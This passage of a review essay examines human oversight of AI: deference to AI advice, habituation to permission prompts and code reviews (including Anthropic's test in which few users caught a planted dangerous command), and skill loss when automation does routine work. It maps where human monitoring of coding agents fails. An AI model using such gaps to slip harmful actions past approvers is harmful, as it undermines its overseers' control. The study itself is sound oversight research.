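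Those numbers probably don't carry over directly to clinics, since the product was simulated and wrong unusually often. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The experts performed better overall with the AI, but about 7% of the time they gave up a correct first judgement for the AI's wrong one. Earlier medical studies had reported rates of 6% to 11%. The 7% rate is lower than the deference rates above, but the two aren't comparable because it leaves out cases that the experts would have got wrong anyway.

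Estimates on a scale also allow partial deference. Researchers measure it by the weight of advice:

w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

An expert who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In a related statistical analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own. Under time pressure, the AI's influence grew and wrong advice led experts further from the truth, though it did not mislead them more often. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. An overseer hurrying to finish a shift may therefore defer more, in which case the effects of fatigue and deference would add up.

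Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about instructions looks too strong if it means that instructions have no effect. In the experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), people who had read a warning that the AI could make mistakes adopted less of its bias. In one experiment, 93% of the warned participants later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. Since most of the unwarned participants also reported noticing errors, noticing that an AI makes errors is evidently not enough to protect people from them.

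Raters who label data face a similar temptation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. This suggests that labelling projects could easily improve their labels by making it as quick to disagree with the AI as to agree with it. Otherwise the AI's mistakes can end up in the labels that developers use to train the next model.

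### Physicians with a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when a seemingly reliable AI gets worse. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then on 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three blocks. In the last block, the picture of the sound also didn't match the audio, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

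The 48 participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether anything about the system had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline.

The physicians need not have deferred very often to produce this result. If their own accuracy and their deference rate stayed the same throughout, the figures for the first and last blocks imply a deference rate (δ) of about 26% and an accuracy of their own (a) of about 78%. They would then have judged about three-quarters of the recordings independently, but in the last block they would still have been about 20 percentage points less accurate than without the AI.

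Half of the physicians had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their classification. This form of cognitive forcing is often proposed as a way to reduce automation bias. In principle it should work, because the overseer has already examined the evidence and has an answer to defend. Schlicker and colleagues predicted that it would help, but in the last block the physicians who classified first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

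The evidence that judging first failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm, which is too uncertain to support a conclusion. The two groups differed significantly in their pattern across the four blocks, but with 24 physicians in each and widely varying scores, the 12.5-point gap in the last block has a standard error of about 7. The physicians' first answers did not get less accurate as the AI got worse, so they still had the skill to do better. But they became less confident in those answers, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that the physicians may have wrongly doubted themselves instead of the AI.

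A hospital could still use the first answers. If physicians are 78% accurate on a two-way choice and their errors are independent of the AI's, their first answers will disagree with a 90%-accurate AI on about 28% of recordings. If the AI is always wrong, they will disagree with it on 78%. Someone who compared the two sets of answers would see the breakdown quickly, even if every physician then adopted the AI's answer. Collecting first answers would take more of the physicians' time, though it might also help them keep their diagnostic skills.

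The experiment is a limited model of a real failure. The AI got worse very quickly and always in the same order, so the effects of its declining accuracy are hard to separate from the effects of time. The mismatch between sound and picture appeared only in the last block, and Schlicker and colleagues can't say how much of the final drop it caused.

### When the checker believes the grader is human

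Some of this might have little to do with AI, because people may be reluctant to change any answer that is already on the page. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) separated this reluctance from deference to AI by showing 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, others that an algorithm had. The mark was always wrong, since some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2. The teachers were also told which of the student's five answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark without much difficulty.

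Teachers who thought the harsh mark came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points away from the fair mark on average, and those who thought it came from an algorithm ended up 1.59 points away. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the gap between the two groups was 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague group's error. With the lenient mark, the supposed source made no detectable difference. Teachers ended up about 1.9 points away when they thought the mark came from a colleague and 1.8 when they thought it came from an algorithm.

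So experts don't always defer to AI more than to people. Most of the error in this experiment appeared whether the mark was labelled as coming from an AI or a person, and the teachers corrected less of it when the mark was too generous. They may have had reasons for that, since several commented that a fair grade should take illness or family circumstances into account.

Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the difference in the harsh case to the teachers' view of how competent and responsible the grader was. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's in both cases. The teachers also gave those ratings after marking the work, so the marking could have influenced the ratings. It seems safer to conclude that a low opinion of an AI does not reliably stop people from deferring to it. A survey of overseers' trust would then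 be a poor substitute for measuring how many errors they catch.

### Time or track record

Each teacher marked only one piece of work, so deference can be present before people have had time to get used to an algorithm. Over months of oversight, δ might rise with time itself, or only with the accuracy that the overseer observes. If it depends on observed accuracy, showing overseers the AI's mistakes should lower it. If it rises with time regardless, perhaps because people inspect less after many routine approvals, an accurate account of the AI's record may not help much.

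There is some evidence that a system's accuracy affects how readily people defer to it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military cadets and the general public, cites a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Consistently accurate systems may therefore get less effective oversight, though their overseers also have fewer errors to catch.

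But people can respond to an AI's accuracy only if they can see it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer hard two-choice questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. Reliance generally started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors, so people did not come to trust the accurate assistants more over the session.

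These participants had little chance of spotting the errors themselves, because students in a preliminary test got only 47% of the questions right. Experts may also struggle without feedback. Most of the physicians did not report the AI's decline, even though their own answers were good enough to reveal it.

Deference also hides disagreements that might lead an overseer to defer less. In the earlier example, an overseer who judges every item independently disagrees with the AI on 18.5% of them. At δ = 0.8, the overseer disagrees on only 3.7%, although the AI is no better. Overseers who judge the AI by how often they disagree with it would see its record improve as they checked less, and might then check even less. δ could then keep rising while the AI's accuracy stayed the same, and the rise would look like an effect of time alone.

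Studies over longer periods don't yet settle the matter. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes research by Kahr and colleagues in which trust changed over a series of legal decisions depending on the AI's accuracy, its explanations and when its errors occurred. It also mentions a study in which experts' trust grew even though they recognised the AI's flaws, which is more consistent with an effect of time. Both findings concern trust, which is not the same as deference. According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), recent reviews have found no agreement on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions.

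To separate the explanations, a study would have to vary time and observed accuracy independently. Researchers could randomly assign overseers to work for several months with an AI that stays either 80% or 95% accurate, and tell half of each group the right answers after every session. Time would be the likelier cause if δ rose equally in all four groups, and observed accuracy would be the likelier cause if δ rose only among overseers who saw a good record. Another group could start late, having read a full account of the AI's record but never worked with it. If this group deferred as much as the overseers who had used the AI for months, that would suggest that information about the record matters more than months of use.

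To measure δ, the researchers would compare the overseers' accuracy when the AI's advice was right with their accuracy when it was wrong. They would randomly choose which cases came with wrong advice, so that those cases were no harder than the rest. Occasional sessions without the AI would show whether the overseers' own accuracy had changed. If δ rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the catch rate in the earlier example would drop from 42.5% to 34%. Detecting that drop with the usual 80% probability would take about 500 cases with wrong advice at the start and another 500 at the end, or ten per overseer each time in a group of 50. It would take somewhat more if overseers differed much in how their deference changed.

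## Habituation to repeated approvals

A person supervising a coding agent may click "approve" a hundred times before a command appears that they should refuse, and by then they may have stopped reading. Habituation is a weakening response to a prompt that someone has seen many times without consequence. *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects* quotes the standard definition, which excludes any decline caused by tired senses or muscles. Psychologists regard habituation as a kind of learning, in which people come to ignore things that have had no consequences for them.

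In principle, an overseer's response to unfamiliar prompts can distinguish habituation from fatigue. A tired overseer does worse on every prompt, while a habituated one mainly overlooks prompts that resemble earlier ones and pays attention again when something looks new. Checking whether rest improves performance is a less reliable test than one might expect, because rest also undoes some habituation as people forget part of what they had learned to ignore.

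Rational trust is hard to distinguish from habituation. A reviewer who has sensibly cut back on checking after 200 good commands should resume careful checking when told that the AI has changed or that mistakes now do more harm, whereas a habituated reviewer may click past the message. Both develop over repeated use, unlike accepting a wrong answer in a single case, which can happen the first time someone uses an AI.

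### Three weeks of security warnings

The clearest evidence of habituation comes from the warnings computers show before a risky action. In one experiment described in *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, the time people spent on a message dropped from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Some of that drop is harmless, since people don't need to reread a message they already know.

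*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reported two longer experiments. In the first, 15 people looked at pictures of warnings in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day on five consecutive days, seeing each warning several times a day. The researchers also showed them 20 new pictures of ordinary software every day. Tired participants would respond less to the new pictures too, so the comparison separates repetition from fatigue. Brain activity and eye movements both showed that attention to the warnings fell within each session and over the week. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to stop the overall decline.

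In the second experiment, 102 students installed and ranked three apps from an unfamiliar app store each weekday for three weeks. They were instructed to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. They saw about five permission warnings a day, roughly a third of which included a risky permission. The share of risky apps they refused fell from 87% to 64%.

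For students who always saw the same warning design, each further warning multiplied the odds of refusing a risky app by about 0.973, according to the statistical model. At that rate the odds halve every 26 warnings, or in a little over five weekdays. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds, although that estimate is quite uncertain.

At the end of the study, the 47 students who saw warnings that kept changing in appearance were still refusing 76% of risky apps, compared with 55% among those who saw a single design. This gap of 21 percentage points is good evidence of habituation. The apps were in fact safe, so students who ignored a warning came to no harm and could reasonably have concluded that the warnings were empty. But a new colour or animation doesn't indicate how dangerous an app is, so students who had only learned that the warnings were empty should have ignored the varied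 ones just as readily. The varied group's own drop, from 87% to 76%, could have come from learning, boredom with the study or habituation to warnings in general.

Habituation to one kind of message can also carry over to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments on how getting used to ordinary notifications weakens people's response to security warnings, even when they can consciously tell the two apart. Making the warnings look or work differently reduced the problem. This seems directly relevant to coding agents. If a request to delete a folder looks just like a request to list its contents, an overseer who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may overlook the harmful one.

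### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and that "approval fatigue" causes people to stop paying close attention to what they approve. A few months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the acceptance rate at 97%.

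Neither figure shows that people had stopped looking. Suppose 1% of an agent's commands are harmful. An overseer who refuses 90% of the harmful commands and 2% of the safe ones approves about 97% of all commands. An overseer who refuses 3% of commands at random also approves 97%, but catches only 3% of the harmful ones. Their approval rates can't be used to tell them apart without knowing which commands they should have refused.

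The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or the mix of users and prompts may have changed. Users can also turn prompts off, which removes those prompts from the count, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, which is more telling because it shows they had not lost the habit of objecting. But people have much more to disagree with in a plan than in a single command.

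Anthropic also directly measured how often people catch a dangerous command. It had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

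This is better evidence than the approval rate, but it doesn't isolate habituation. The decline happened within a session, so fatigue could have contributed, and testers who had clicked through 50 prompts by then may have been the hastier ones. The testers' own files weren't at stake, so they had little reason to read carefully. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and it didn't give the testers' false-alarm rate, which would help show whether they had become reluctant to object or weren't reading at all. Even so, these problems together are unlikely to explain a catch rate as low as 5% for clearly dangerous commands.

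Experienced users also change how they supervise. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% with experience. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching for problems. This is plausible, and a person who watches well may be a better overseer than one who approves every step by reflex.

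The figures don't show how well people do it. An interruption may correct a dangerous action or just add a forgotten instruction. Anthropic notes that some users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start but taken a while to change the default settings. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it, so those with the most sessions may be the more trusting users. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* is more pessimistic than the earlier analysis. It warns that monitoring requires users who are technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes off course, which becomes harder as its commands get more complicated.

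A developer who used approvals as training data would face the same ambiguity. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests and surveyed another 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. An agent that learned from its approval log might conclude that its user was happy for it to delete folders, when the user had approved the request without reading it.

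### Four hundred code reviewers

Code review offers a longer record. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared software project, which a reviewer can approve, send back for changes or just comment on. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by AI agents on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The reviews spanned about seven months in 2025 and came from 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten such requests. The researchers put each person's reviews in chronological order and divided them into tenths.

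| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments only | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The rise in approvals is smaller between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of reviewers approved more often, 28% approved less often, and the rest did not change. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of reviews and the last. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review than before, while those with stable approval rates wrote about as many as before.

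Meanwhile, the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. This figure includes the time a request spent waiting, so the increase doesn't mean that people spent longer reading.

Yu and colleagues considered three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have rationally come to trust the agents, they may have had a growing backlog that delayed their reviews and ended in approval, or they may have become habituated and inspected less. The researchers favour habituation combined with a growing workload, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. They argue that reviewers who merely trusted the agents more would have approved more often but kept inspecting as closely.

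Two problems weaken that argument. Rational trust also leads people to inspect less, so reduced effort doesn't rule out rational trust. The number of comments depends on both how many faults the code has and how hard the reviewer looks. If the agents' code had improved, equally careful reviewers would have approved more of it and written fewer comments.

The study did not measure code quality, and all four main agents received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the rise in approvals would be rational if the agents had improved, and they tried to rule this out with indirect evidence. The typical size of a pull request stayed the same, which suggests that the tasks weren't getting smaller but is weak evidence of how well the agents did them. A reviewer's approvals were more closely related to the number of reviews they had done than to the date. But the two rise together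 for any one reviewer, and half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, so their effects are hard to separate. People who reviewed several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points. This is evidence against an improvement in just one agent, but all three could have improved at once.

The researchers also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 37.8% of these, compared with 30.7% of the agents' requests. By June, approvals of human work had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents, so reviewers were evidently not becoming more lenient about everything. But the same pattern would appear if the agents had improved and the human contributors had not, so the comparison doesn't help distinguish habituation from rational trust.

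*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, makes it less convincing that reviewers became careless. It confirmed that approvals had risen, and found that the rise was gradual. But the remaining comments had not deteriorated. They averaged 17.6 words in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last, and they referred to specific code about as often. So reviewers seem to have commented on fewer things, but no less carefully. They may have read some requests properly and approved others without doing so, or they may have read everything and found less to criticise.

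To find out which, researchers would need to measure how many faults the reviewers missed, either by planting faults or by tracing later bugs back to the reviews that let them through. For now, the study is good evidence that reviewers became more approving of AI-written code, but weak evidence that they became worse at checking it.

### When inspecting stops being worthwhile

Even a perfectly rational reviewer will eventually stop inspecting a reliable AI. Let p be the probability that the next output contains an error, q the chance that an inspection finds the error if there is one, L the loss from letting an error through, and c the cost of inspecting. Inspecting is worthwhile only if

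p × q × L > c.

The reviewer doesn't know p and has to estimate it. Suppose they begin with a uniform prior, which means that they consider every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. If the error rate is p, the probability of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaging p over the range from 0 to 1, with each value weighted by that probability, gives

expected error rate = ∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2).

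For example, if an inspection takes one minute and finds 40% of errors, and a missed error takes 125 minutes to repair, then q × L is 50 minutes, or 50 times as long as the inspection.

| Clean inspections so far | Expected error rate | Expected saving from the next inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 minutes |
| 8 | 10% | 5 minutes |
| 18 | 5% | 2.5 minutes |
| 48 | 2% | 1 minute |
| 98 | 1% | 30 seconds |

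After 48 clean inspections, the next one only breaks even, and after 49, another isn't worth doing. This reviewer isn't tired or habituated, and seems to have good reason to stop.

But the calculation wrongly assumes that every output that passes inspection is sound, although this reviewer misses 60% of errors. Real reviewers could easily make the same mistake. A reviewer who allowed for the misses would estimate the error rate after 48 clean inspections at about 5%, and would keep inspecting until there had been about 123. (If inspections find only a fraction q of errors, the expected error rate after n clean inspections is roughly 1/(q(n + 2)) when n is large.) Reviewers who overestimate their own catch rate therefore stop inspecting too early.

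Bad luck can have the same effect. If the true error rate is 4%, each inspection saves two minutes on average and is worth doing. But each has only a 1.6% chance of turning up an error, so 46% of reviewers would see 48 clean cases in a row. Those who took every clean case as proof of sound work would then stop inspecting.

A reviewer who has stopped inspecting sees only the errors that cause visible trouble, so their estimate of the AI's error rate stays at 2%. If an update then raises the actual rate to 20%, each inspection would save ten minutes, but the reviewer still doesn't inspect because the AI looks as reliable to them as before.

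The rule is also short-sighted, because it counts only the errors that an inspection might catch and leaves out what the reviewer would learn from it. This matters most if the AI can change. Suppose the reviewer believes that the error rate is now 1%, with a 1% chance each day of an update that raises it to 20%. After t days without inspecting, the expected error rate is 1% + 19% × (1 − 0.99^t), which passes the 2% threshold on the sixth day. A rational reviewer would inspect again then, and also after any announced update. Someone who kept approving without inspecting in either case would be habituated or would wrongly believe that the AI never changes.

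People have to decide whether to read a permission prompt before they know what it contains, so L has to be an average over harmless and dangerous commands. L also has to include only the reviewer's own loss. Anthropic's testers had almost nothing to lose, so the model predicts that they would click through even if they weren't habituated. Similarly, employees whose mistakes mainly hurt customers may stop reading sooner than their employer would like.

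### What happens after a visible failure

*Looks Fine to Me* tested whether an obvious failure makes people check more carefully afterwards. In its main experiment, 36 people used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the tests provided, and in two it had a silent defect (one the tests did not reveal). The instructions warned participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

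They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Such overconfidence would make a rational reviewer stop too early.

In 65 of the 71 cases, however, participants still checked beyond the required tests, for example by reading the code or trying their own examples. A targeted check produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they failed to recognise what the evidence meant. These are failures of detection (a low q), and persuading people to inspect more often would only partly fix them. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were about as likely to do extra checks in both rounds, but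 the second-round checks seemed better aimed.

Overall, people caught silent defects about equally often before and after they had seen a visible failure. Timing may matter, though. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

If that difference is real, it is hard to explain as rational trust. In the earlier example, a reviewer who found an error after 48 clean inspections would raise their estimate of the error rate from 2% to about 4%, and would need another 49 clean cases before stopping again. A single correct task should make hardly any difference. Participants who relaxed that quickly were probably responding to how recently something had gone wrong and giving little weight to the agent's overall record. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and some of the tasks were much harder than others,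 so the result justifies a larger experiment but isn't reliable on its own.

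## Loss of skill when the AI does the routine work

A reviewer who has got used to clicking "approve" may still find an error once something makes them look. A reviewer who has lost the skill can look as hard as they like and still miss it. Unaided skill is an overseer's sensitivity (d′) when they work without the AI's help. (Someone who defers to the AI may still have the skill and simply not be using it.)

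A person's unaided skill can fall without anyone noticing, because an organisation normally sees only how well the person and the AI do together. If an automated checker gets better at flagging errors while the person using it gets worse at finding them, their joint results can stay the same or improve.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why this might happen. Automation leaves people to handle the abnormal cases but takes away the ordinary work that kept them able to do so. Gan and Gan (2026) model the same concern mathematically in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. The evidence that skill declines this way comes mainly from medicine and aviation.

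### Colonoscopy in Poland

Doctors perform colonoscopies partly to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this rate at four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for marking suspicious spots on the screen. The AI then turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from AI-free days in the three months after.

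The detection rate without AI, meaning the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This rate depends on how many patients have adenomas as well as how often doctors find them. If 40% of patients had adenomas in both periods, doctors would have found at least one in 71% of those patients in the first period and 56% in the second. All 19 doctors were experienced and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

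But the patients may not have been comparable. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could see more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each patient, and the researchers had no data on how long the inspections took. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Regression to the mean could also have contributed. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest drops, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

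Detection was also lower than expected on days with AI. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If neither the doctors nor the patients had changed, the rate with AI should have been about 34%, but it was 25.3%. Something may therefore have lowered detection both with and without AI. Lost skill could explain this, but so could hurried examinations or patients with fewer adenomas.

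Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI may have made doctors less motivated and focused when they worked without it. Doctors affected this way might recover quickly if they learned that the AI was gone for good.

In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on the AI to spot polyps may practise spotting them less and give more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their own study "hypothesis-generating".

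### Newer colonoscopy studies

In a Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

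| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards than before. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp fell by 7% (odds ratio 0.93), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.76 to 1.12. Its lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. They also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

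Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be a temporary effect that disappears once the AI is gone. That is plausible, but their design could also miss a real loss of skill. The experienced doctors performed an average of 174 examinations each after the AI was removed. If they needed the first 20 to regain their skill, the early decline would barely affect their average performance.

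A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish result, because its doctors also alternated between working with and without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre that had put AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived kept their higher rate, and the others showed no significant change.

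This study wasn't randomised either, and its patients may have differed between the rooms. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors working without AI found about twice as many invasive cancers, and suggested that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In the *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team reported 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and attributed the gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. If that is right, similar differences could have hidden a decline over time.

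In the largest recent study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) compared 42 American veterans' facilities randomly assigned to receive AI with 97 that did not receive it. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where the AI was available and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% elsewhere. The study did not test doctors without the AI after they had used it, so it does not show whether their unaided skill changed. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, a quarter of the 124 doctors surveyed worried about relying on the AI too much. The veterans' health service has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities.

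Together, these studies give little reason to think that experienced doctors permanently lose their skill at spotting polyps within months. They don't rule out a temporary decline on days without AI, or a slower loss of skill among doctors who almost always work with it.

### Airline pilots

Pilots have long worked with automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. They could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of where the aircraft is takes "flat-out intellectual work".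 The researchers suggested that pilots may keep these thinking skills only if they stay mentally engaged while the automation flies.

Pilots may lose hand-flying skill too. Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did. The study compared different pilots, though, and those who enjoy flying by hand may practise more and be better at it.

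Pilots may not know that their flying has got worse. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres by instruments alone. The pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but their average performance on every manoeuvre was below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate. Gillen had no earlier test of the same pilots, so the result doesn't prove a decline. But it suggests that overseers' opinions of their own skill, like their trust in the AI, can't replace a test.

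Reviewing an AI's output is almost entirely mental work, so Casner's results suggest that overseers are at risk of losing skill. Gan and Gan cite a 1998 review that also found that unused cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

Gan and Gan's model shows how an organisation could let its people's skills run down even if it foresaw the loss and bore all the harm from missed errors. Detection in the model depends on three sources of evidence. There is baseline evidence, which even people without special training can use, then the skill of trained people, and finally an automated checker that sometimes stops working. If the sources are independent, their contributions add up in the square of d′:

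d′² = baseline + human skill + checker.

Gan and Gan set the baseline at 0.25 and fix the false-alarm rate at 5%. The catch rate is then Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal distribution below x.

Each extra unit of evidence usually raises the catch rate by less than the one before. Suppose training could raise human skill from 2 to 3. With no checker, the catch rate would rise from 44% to 56%. With a weak checker that contributes 2.25, it would rise from 68% to 76%. With a strong checker that contributes 16, it would rise only from 99.6% to 99.7%, so the training hardly seems worth paying for. Training helps most when the checker is down, but the organisation gives this benefit little weight if the checker is rarely down.

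In the full model, the organisation repeatedly decides how much routine work to leave to people as practice and how much extra training to buy, trying to minimise the combined cost of practice, training and missed errors. The table gives the results after the checker has worked for a long time without interruption. The figures are simulated, and Gan and Gan chose the inputs for illustration instead of estimating them from data.

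| | Weak checker | Medium checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Human skill | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Catch rate with the checker | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Catch rate when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Catch rate ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

With the strong checker, the organisation catches nearly all errors until the checker fails, and then misses almost four in five. It starts retraining people immediately, so most of the gap closes within ten periods.

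The strong checker can still be worth buying. Over a long run of good and bad periods, an organisation using it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for one using the weak checker. During failures, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the human overseers are for. If they are mainly there to take over when the checker fails, the organisation needs a minimum catch rate for those periods. In the simulation, guaranteeing at least 50% would add about 15% to the total cost with the strong checker and nothing with the other two.

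An organisation could also make people flag more readily during a failure. Allowing a 20% false-alarm rate would raise the strong-checker organisation's initial catch rate from 21.5% to 50.6% without extra skill, though someone would have to deal with the false alarms.

### When the argument fails

A better checker lowers the value of human skill only if extra evidence has diminishing returns. In the model, whether it does depends on the sign of

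d′² − a·d′ + 1,

where a is the z-value of the share of acceptable work that passes, or 1.645 at a 5% false-alarm rate. A positive value means diminishing returns. The lowest value the expression can take is 1 − a²/4, so it is always positive if a is below 2, which means a false-alarm rate above 2.28%.

With a stricter limit on false alarms, the result can reverse when the evidence is weak, and a slightly better checker can make human skill more valuable. At a 1% false-alarm rate, raising d′² from 1 to 2 adds 8.9 percentage points to the catch rate, and raising it from 2 to 3 adds 9.5. The typical error looks too mild to flag under such a strict limit, but each bit of evidence brings it closer to being flagged, which makes the next bit more useful. But if the checker and the baseline evidence together catch at least half of the errors, a better checker still reduces the incentive to train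 people.

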